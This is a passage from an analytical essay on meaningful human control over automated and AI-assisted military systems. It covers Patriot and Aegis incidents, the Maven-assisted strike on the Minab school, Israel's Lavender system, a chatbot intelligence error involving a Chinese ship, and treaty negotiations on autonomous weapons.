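After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy spent seven years studying how people worked with Aegis and redesigned its displays to remove obvious sources of error. Bode and Watts describe the changes but doubt that display design can solve the whole problem. The Gettysburg incident supports their doubt, since a clearer picture of the aircraft would have helped little while the identification equipment was failing. The crew needed a display that made the failure obvious. Navy officials told TWZ that similar software faults affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the incident.

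A machine can also show how likely it is to be right. McGuirl and Sarter tested this with 30 flight instructors in a simulator (*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, 2006). The instructors had an aid that advised them how to respond to ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Those who saw its changing confidence had fewer ice-related stalls and were more likely to reverse a bad decision.

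This is good evidence that stated uncertainty can help, even when time is short. However, the pilots benefited because the aid's confidence fell when it was more likely to be wrong. At Thule, the system gave its false warning a certainty of 99.9 per cent. A learned model in unfamiliar surroundings may report equally high confidence in a wrong answer, so the military would have to test both its answers and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, in conditions like those where crews will use it.

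Kahn is optimistic about training because armed forces have far more control than most companies over how their people learn, practise and use equipment. After 2003 the Army changed Patriot training, and crews now practise incidents like the two shootdowns and learn how to question the system's identification of a target. Hawley writes that the most important change was perhaps the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one. He writes that crews still had incidents like those of 2003 in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

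## Human approval of targets chosen with AI

Patriot and Aegis crews had to judge aircraft that they thought were coming towards them. Armies also attack buildings and people on lists that they prepare in advance, and the United States and Israel now use AI to help compile those lists. Such software is a decision-support system, which gathers information and recommends targets but leaves the formal decision to a person. Officially, a human is therefore in the loop for every attack, and is usually not rushed by an approaching weapon.

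### From data to a proposed target

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical article in Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff can plan a whole strike in Maven, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system. Maven can then suggest targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions.

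*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the role people play in selecting targets. Someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander approves it, usually a three-star general or admiral, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. This appears to be a stronger check than SAGE had, where a single weapons director could commit a fighter, though the additional reviewers add little if they all rely on the same record.

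The AI's contribution depends on the target. Software may have to find a moving vehicle by recognising it in images, whereas a fixed building is usually already listed in a database that people have compiled over many years. Albergotti writes that the American military has designed its AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. If somebody mislabelled a building in the database years earlier, the software can work as intended and still recommend the wrong target.

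### Lavender

The Israeli system Lavender identified people as targets. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that early in the war in Gaza, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions about who belonged to Hamas, although the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

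The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. This conflicts with the officers' account of what Lavender did. The accounts of the reviews conflict less, because the army described what its rules required, while the officers described what they did in practice.

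The error rate is also less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University as writing that only around 90 per cent of the targets were legitimate. Her figure probably comes from the same reporting as the error rate, in which case it does not confirm that rate.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 180 names in an hour. If a tenth were wrong, 18 of those people would have been wrongly marked as militants. Confirming that the target was a man would expose a mistake only when Lavender had marked a woman. To find the other mistakes, an officer would have to review the intelligence on each person, which would take much longer.

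If each review had taken ten minutes, the army would have needed 30 officers to match one officer working at the reported speed of 20 seconds per name. It could have assigned more officers or approved fewer names. Commanders may have feared that a delay would let militants escape or attack, but they did not have to approve each name within 20 seconds to stop an incoming bomber or missile.

### The school in Minab

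The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One of the first was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where most of those killed were children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media put the death toll at 175 or more.

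Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote in March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. The American government has not formally accepted that finding. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg reporting, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November, so most accounts of the cause rely on unnamed officials.

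Satellite images provide firmer evidence. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but the Post's analysis found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area appeared on Google Earth as early as 2017.

The American records did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for updating it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a separate intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. In a letter to the Secretary of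 Defense, Senator Tim Kaine's office objected that the school had "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

SAGE's program marked a track "lost" when new radar returns stopped matching it, but the entry for Minab kept its military label for about ten years after the wall was built.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. Images from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, so their age alone does not explain the mistake. Someone must have missed these signs or accepted the existing label without looking for them.

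According to CNN's sources, as reported by Common Dreams, commanders "bypassed warnings" that the database was badly out of date, for reasons of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

### How long the reviewers had

One team reviewing 1,000 targets in turn during the first day would have had 86 seconds for each. However, the missiles hit the school within about two hours of the first strikes, so somebody had almost certainly approved it as a target before the war began.

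Much of the list was far older. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been developing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades, and another source said that hundreds more were added in the final weeks. The Israeli army has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. By 11 March, they had hit about 8,900 targets. If the preparation took 5,000 hours and covered all of these, the average was 34 minutes per target, including the time to find it.

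The check before the strike was the last good chance to notice that the building had become a school. Albergotti reports that people would have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours beforehand. If they noticed anything odd, the usual practice was to request a computer comparison of satellite images. If each reviewer worked 24 hours over those two days, fifty reviewers would have had 72 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets, ten would have had 14 minutes, and one would have had 86 seconds.

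The number of reviewers is not public, but the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a strongly anti-Trump commentator's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Even 14 minutes would have been enough for an internet search. Albergotti writes that a search or a closer look at the satellite images could have prevented the disaster, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The American military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central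 Command carried it out.

The reviewers needed time to check other sources, because the database entry was wrong and spending another hour rereading it would not have helped. They could have learned about the school from the 2019 note, recent images or public listings.

### Who or what chose the school

Küsters and Conradie wrote in April 2026 that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, had identified the school as a target. They cite two articles, but the headline of one, from the Guardian, begins "AI Got the Blame for the Iran School Bombing", which does little to support the claim. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled the target lists. The former defence official who spoke to the Post would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

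Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. Chennamkulath (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, reports in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the Pentagon's investigators attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

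These accounts are mostly compatible. People could have mislabelled the building, Maven could have recommended it because of the label, and a commander could have approved the recommendation. Nobody has publicly identified the commander or established what that person looked at.

According to Erfan, some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. If they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, that was automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". The staff may have relied on a check that the company did not think it was providing.

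After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

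The public information is probably the most useful addition, because a map or business listing can be right when the military database is wrong. But Maven cannot correct the database itself, so an analyst has to notice a flag and get the entry changed or the target removed. In 2019, an analyst's discovery led to neither. Reviewers may also look less carefully at targets that Maven has not flagged.

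### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In another case during the war, people discovered the mistake before acting on it. On 18 September 2026 CNN reported, citing four unnamed sources, that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) says that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's requests for comment. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that Central Command did not immediately reply either.

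An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format of an intelligence report, which the military circulated internally.

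Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. One source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The published accounts do not identify who ordered the interception or how long that person had to consider it. The person who approved it may have seen only the finished report, which had the same format as any other. Similarly, a false hostile track in a SAGE computer would have looked like a real one on every console. Officials caught the error by rechecking the evidence behind the report, but it is unclear what prompted them to do so.

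Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had never questioned where their information came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest before writing anything. But Schuler notes that the American military has no single standard for verifying AI-produced information, so whether the analyst checked may have depended on habit.

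Boarding a ship is an obvious way to find out what it is carrying, much as a SAGE crew could send a fighter pilot to look at an unidentified aircraft. But while a pilot could usually look and turn away, armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship could have started a fight before they opened any containers. Checking the documents first added only the time it took to read them.

### The September hearing and the case for speed

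Two days before CNN's report, members of Congress held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research organisations and a university, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

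Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the witnesses, later told O'Connor that military staff will make mistakes because they have very little time to check that AI-assisted recommendations concern legitimate targets. He also warned that a design flaw can have very large effects because software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. A fault in Maven could affect every list it helps to produce, while a careless analyst may spoil only a few entries.

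Cooper made the military's case on 11 March, saying that AI let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He said people would always decide what to shoot and when. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that its speed was also reducing Iran's ability to strike back. A faster decision may save lives, including those of civilians, if it allows an attack to destroy a missile launcher before its crew can fire.

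This argument is strong when targets may soon move or attack, but weaker for a building that had stood in the same place for years. Surprise still matters for some fixed targets, because people and equipment may leave once the war has begun. But even if the neighbouring naval base had to be hit in the first hours, that was no reason to attack the school.

AI can also free up time for checking targets. Suppose a target takes four hours to prepare and software reduces this to ten minutes. A staff with 400 working hours could then prepare 2,400 targets instead of 100. Or it could still prepare 100 and spend the three hours and 50 minutes saved on each one looking for reasons not to attack it. Albergotti argues that AI can take in far more information than the people who compiled the Iranian target list and would probably not have made their mistake.

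The American military used much of the time it saved to strike more targets. Sources told Axios that by July, Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The war continued, and Feldstein argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was failing to check the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine had made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in AI tools, "so they don't get them".

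### Who sets the pace

SAGE crews could not control how quickly Soviet bombers approached. In the earlier example of a raid, each weapons director had thirty seconds per bomber, and waiting would only have brought the bombers closer to the cities.

The reported time for approving a Lavender target was ten seconds shorter, although the officers were working through a list that their own side had produced. The United States and Israel chose the date of the first attack in Iran and how many targets to include. By the review-time formula, the same number of reviewers would have had twice as long for each target if the attack had covered 500 targets on the first day. Postponing the attack by a week would have given them even more time, though it might also have given Iran more warning.

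Staffing is slower to change. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs. An officer preparing a campaign in 2026 could not have added hundreds of trained analysts in a few weeks, but could have limited the number of targets to as many as the available analysts could check.

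A planned campaign also gives reviewers better opportunities to check their information. A SAGE crew had to send a fighter to inspect an aircraft that could reach a city within twenty minutes. The reviewers of the Minab site could have looked at years of satellite pictures and searched the internet, without sending anyone.

Once a war is under way, the enemy again sets some of the deadlines. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away within minutes, before a lawyer can finish reviewing the strike. Commanders could put such targets in a separate queue with its own reviewers, so that the rush to attack a launcher does not shorten the check on a building.

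## What counts as meaningful human control

The commander who approved the strike on the school in Minab was in the loop, and so were the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Diplomats, campaigners and philosophers call what may have been missing in such cases "meaningful human control". They mostly agree that a person's role in an attack must be more than a formality, but they disagree about what that role must include and whether a person can exercise control in advance.

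Whether a person is in the loop depends on which task the loop covers, so the phrase alone doesn't settle what counts as meaningful human control. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also objects that the term sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement. SAGE had the same ambiguity. An officer was in the loop for the launch of a BOMARC missile, but the missile's final search and dive needed no human involvement.

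### Three definitions

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the idea of meaningful human control in a 2013 paper on British policy, according to Bode and Watts. The group wanted people to have this control over each attack. In a memorandum that November, it set three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and the reasons for choosing the target. One of them has to start the attack with a deliberate action, and they have to answer for the result.

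The demand for control over individual attacks rules out a general permission to fire, but "attack" can be read broadly. If it can cover a whole battle, as "initiate" might in the American law on strategic defence, one approval could authorise hundreds of shots.

A weapon could also meet the second requirement if its operator had to press a button, even if he always pressed it. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), on a draft United Nations text, supported treating a weapon as autonomous if it needed only "nominal human input" after activation. The group did not want governments to escape the rules by adding a button.

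The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their first condition, "tracking", is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a captain wants a ship's gun to destroy missiles and spare airliners. The gun could satisfy this condition while he is asleep if it reliably distinguishes missiles from airliners, but it fails if it fires at anything fast, even if he has his hand on the switch.

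Their other condition, "tracing", is that one can trace the system's actions back to at least one of its designers or users. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

This account helps to explain how a Patriot crew could operate the system without having meaningful control over it. It is harder to use as a rule, because somebody has to decide whose reasons count, and an engineer, a commander and a government may want different things from the same weapon. A learned model can also appear to track the right reason when it is responding to something that usually accompanies it. For example, a model might recognise tanks by the muddy ground around them, and tests held only on muddy ground would probably not reveal the mistake.

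The American standard leaves more to the military's discretion. The Pentagon adopted Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, since the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without seeing each target.

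The directive is more specific about testing, requiring that a weapon work as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military can use them. The 2023 version exempts some weapons from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or very large missile attacks, which leave operators the least time for supervision.

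DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon already applies something close to meaningful human control in targeting, though its rules are scattered, and that it should adopt the standard openly. If he is right, the American government could accept the phrase without changing much. But unless the rules also state a minimum level of control, it would be hard to say that any particular commander had fallen below it.

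### What governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that did not define control or provide a way to check that either country complied.

The statement covered the decision but not the warning that might prompt it. If an AI system falsely reported an attack, and a president believed it and ordered retaliation, a human would still have made the decision. The statement also did not specify which human has to decide. Eisenhower's advance authorization would have satisfied it, because officers and pilots would have decided to fire each nuclear weapon, even if the President learned of the explosion only afterwards.

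An American rule from the same year went further. DiNapoli reports that the White House barred government agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's nuclear decisions. The addition of "informing" is important because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began with faulty information.

Negotiations on other weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. It described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without an operator's intervention.

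In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the adopted text may cover a lot, because it requires only that a weapon's components operate together. Earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Under the adopted text, in a network of many sensors and weapons, the combination that counts as the weapon could change from one engagement to the next. SAGE would have posed the same problem, because its radars, computers and missiles stood hundreds of miles apart and served different targets from minute to minute.

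Shortly before the definition was adopted, the group's chair explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people limit it to a class of targets and it chooses among those targets, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The definition seems to exclude a weapon sent against a particular target or formation that people have picked.

This definition also seems to exclude Maven, at least when a commander approves the targets and people carry out the attack. A treaty based on it might therefore not have applied to the strike on Minab. Sari's reading would include such software if it were part of a network with a weapon that could attack by itself.

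The experts agreed more readily on the need for human control than on its legal force. In GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, they provisionally agreed that weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to comply with the law. They listed measures to achieve this, such as limiting the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. A machine was not to change these limits significantly without human intervention, and people had to be able to switch it off in time. Before the final text was adopted in September, Turkey's delegate said that its references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control".

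The treaty's 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. A draft mandate published in October would have had them negotiate a treaty, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that month, a sign of wide support.

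But decisions under the convention need consensus, and some countries objected to the word "negotiate". On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They have not decided whether the instrument will be binding. The conference president said the talks should establish which weapons international law can forbid and which it can only regulate. ThePrint had reported in March that Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient.

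### Approve, veto, limit or ban

A person who must approve every attack may notice a reason to stop that nobody wrote into the software. Approval also makes it clear who decided. DiNapoli quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who said the law creates an expectation that "the human at the end of the delivery chain" will be the last to assess whether an attack is proportionate.

However, the last person in the chain sees only what earlier stages have passed on. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that before people begin their review, AI has already narrowed the choices they think they have. A commander who picks the best of three strikes may never learn that the software discarded a fourth option, to wait. People also cannot approve each attack when there is no time. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought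 every autonomous decision could have a human in the loop.

A person who can veto attacks, rather than having to approve each one, is free to concentrate on the doubtful ones. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, the commander of NORAD, asked for this in 2020. He told senators that in some of NORAD's systems the human "is the loop", rather than just being in it. He wanted people on the loop, with machines doing what they could and humans making the ethical decisions.

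The main objection to giving a person only a veto is that an attack goes ahead if they are distracted, overloaded or too trusting. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to examine only 40 but catches every mistake among them. If each attack needs approval, the other 60 don't happen. If the reviewer has only a veto, all 60 go ahead and about six hit the wrong target.

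The default has the opposite consequences when the targets are missiles approaching a ship. If each shot needs approval, the ship cannot fire at the 60 missiles that nobody has had time to review. A veto is therefore easier to justify for a ship under attack than for a list of buildings. But it is a real check only if the reviewer can discover a mistake in the time available, and the Patriot crews could not.

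Others think people can exercise control mainly by setting limits beforehand on the targets, the place and the duration. A captain who turns on an automatic gun for an hour, in waters he knows are clear of aircraft, may have thought more carefully than an officer with three seconds to approve each shot. On this view, a user has controlled an autonomous weapon if it does what the user intended, even if nobody supervises it. An archer can't call back an arrow, but nobody would say that the arrow acted on its own or that the archer didn't mean to shoot.

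The comparison with an arrow is weaker for a weapon that stays active for hours. An archer chooses a target and the arrow lands seconds later, so the facts have little time to change. Someone who releases a drone to search for vehicles has only described a target, and the drone may find something that fits the description but that the user would never have attacked. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. Tanks, warships and military radars are less likely to become civilian objects between the decision and the strike, so the committee wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Earlier drafts included that restriction, but the Group of Governmental Experts had removed it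 by August.

Several proposals from 2026 would likewise place human judgement earlier than final approval. Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, count people as meaningfully involved if they can understand, challenge or override a system's outputs, either when the decision comes or through their authority over its design. They rely more on design as systems become more autonomous. They would also require human approval when a conflict reached set levels of escalation, and keep logs that others could audit. In a related article, summarised by Developments Today, they propose building a commander's intentions into the software from the start. Developments Today notes that those intentions may be ambiguous or change during the battle.

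Under this approach, people would decide in advance how the software should choose, which addresses the problem of options disappearing before a commander sees them. But Annett and Giordano would increase human involvement when the risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short, and in air defence high risk and short time often coincide. A mass raid in 1960 would have required the most careful judgement when SAGE's crews had the least time for it. The proposal does not specify whether to favour human involvement or autonomy in such a case.

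The remaining position is to ban weapons that people can't adequately supervise. The ICRC's case is most convincing for weapons aimed at people. The law protects a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, but a machine would have to recognise this in the confusion of battle. The committee finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would obtain them. It proposes banning any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target description represents people.

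Supporters of a ban also argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Sanchez Miguel Castro, 2026) quotes an IBM training manual's warning that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. The usual reply is that people and states still have legal duties when a machine fires. That is correct, but it may still be hard to prove what any one person did wrong.

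A ban on every weapon that acts too fast for supervision would leave ships defenceless against the fastest missiles. The ICRC's version avoids this problem, because a missile is neither a person nor a civilian object. Verifying compliance with a ban would be a harder problem. Patriot can wait for approval or fire automatically, and an inspector examining the launcher could not tell which setting the crew would choose in a war.

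### How practice lowers the standard

While diplomats have argued about future weapons, armed forces have used automated air defence for decades. Bode and Watts contend that this practice has already lowered the standard for what counts as human control. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In the kinds of systems they studied, people had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks.

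The standard for human control fell gradually, without any government announcing a lower one. Each new automated feature looked like a small addition to a system that people already accepted, and crews and commanders came to regard the result as normal. By the time diplomats asked how much human control was enough, the armed forces of at least 89 countries had air defence systems with some automated functions. A treaty that accepted current practice would make the lower standard law.

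Bode and Watts set three conditions for control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses; they must understand the situation around them; and they must be able to scrutinise the machine's choice and stop the attack. Bode and Watts want treaty law to include these conditions. They think better training is necessary but not sufficient, and that operators are currently "set up to fail".

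Their evidence that the standard of human control has fallen is less complete than their evidence for a problem. Four systems that shot down the wrong aircraft show how control can fail, but not how often it succeeds. Showing a decline also requires an earlier period when the standard was higher. SAGE offers some support, since an officer had to commit every weapon, while Patriot later had a mode in which it fired unless somebody stopped it. But in 1952 SAGE's designers proposed assigning weapons automatically, with a manual override, so the idea that a veto might be enough is as old as computerised air defence.

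Faster missiles also explain part of the change. Nobody could have approved each shot at the Iraqi Scuds the way a SAGE officer approved an attack on a bomber. But missile speed doesn't explain why commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode among friendly aircraft in 2003, when Iraq was flying very few aircraft of its own. A practice suited to one danger had become routine in another, much as Bode and Watts describe.

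In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected. In both cases, much of the public discussion focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the system had left them with limited control and confusing information.

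Elish argues that a nominal human role can be worse than none, because it makes an accident look like one person's failure and gives the makers less reason to change the design. The Patriot investigators' view that an officer could have aborted the shot at the Navy F-18 fits this pattern. Still, operators sometimes do have a fair chance to prevent a disaster. The air defence officer on the Vincennes had correct information about the airliner's height but did not check it.

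After Minab, by contrast, no operator has so far publicly taken the blame, the commander remains unnamed, and Palantir has said it was not responsible for faults in the intelligence. The tracing condition would rule out both an operator who takes the blame without having had control and a chain of people in which nobody takes the blame.

### SAGE by these standards

People were more involved in SAGE than in many later systems, but the system would not have passed every test.

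| Standard | Where SAGE met it | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's three requirements | An officer committed every weapon | Officers often had to ask for the evidence behind a track |
| Tracking | Automatic labels erred on the side of not attacking | An overloaded program could drop an unidentified aircraft |
| Tracing | Senior officers controlled the BOMARC launch switches | A maintenance error could have launched missiles that nobody meant to fire |
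| Directive 3000.09 | People chose each target | Tracking failed under heavy jamming |
| Limits set beforehand | Rules restricted targets and places | The nuclear authorization lasted about twenty years |
| Bode and Watts's conditions | Crews could send a pilot to look | A large raid left no time for that |
| US-China statement | People decided to fire nuclear weapons | It set no requirement that SAGE would have failed |

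Most of these results depend heavily on the weapon. Sending a fighter with conventional missiles meets Article 36's requirements well, because the pilot could check the computer's choice himself and refuse to fire. A BOMARC launch also began with a deliberate action, but nobody got new information about the target before the attack.

SAGE's program did not always track the reasons of the people it served. Its cautious rules for calling an aircraft hostile matched what they wanted, but its rules for freeing track channels when all were full did not. A commander would have wanted to know which aircraft was more dangerous before dropping one, but the program selected which one to drop without that information.

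The BOMARC switch that Boeing later corrected failed both of the philosophers' conditions. It could have launched the missiles when no one had a reason to fire them. The technician would not have known what the switch would do, and the engineers had not foreseen it. An inquiry could have identified the person who turned the switch, but that person would have been a good example of Elish's crumple zone. No such inquiry took place in peacetime, so there is no way to tell whether the Air Force would have blamed its operators or its equipment.

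SAGE's weapons would probably not have counted as autonomous under the American definition. Directive 3000.09 classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it finds them with its own sensor after launch. BOMARC fits that description, as long as the missile found the bomber the director had chosen and not another aircraft nearby. The experts' 2026 definition seems to give the same result.

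SAGE would have had more trouble meeting the directive's requirement for realistic testing. The Deep River tests and Sky Shield showed that jamming and chaff could badly disrupt its tracking, but the Air Force kept using the system. Even an officer with good judgement could have had no track to act on.

The rules for nuclear weapons come closest to control through prior limits. Eisenhower's authorization limited the targets and the area but not the duration. A modern commander might switch on an automatic gun for an hour, but Eisenhower's authorization stayed in force as the threat changed from bombers to missiles. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs had to override it for the defence of Florida.
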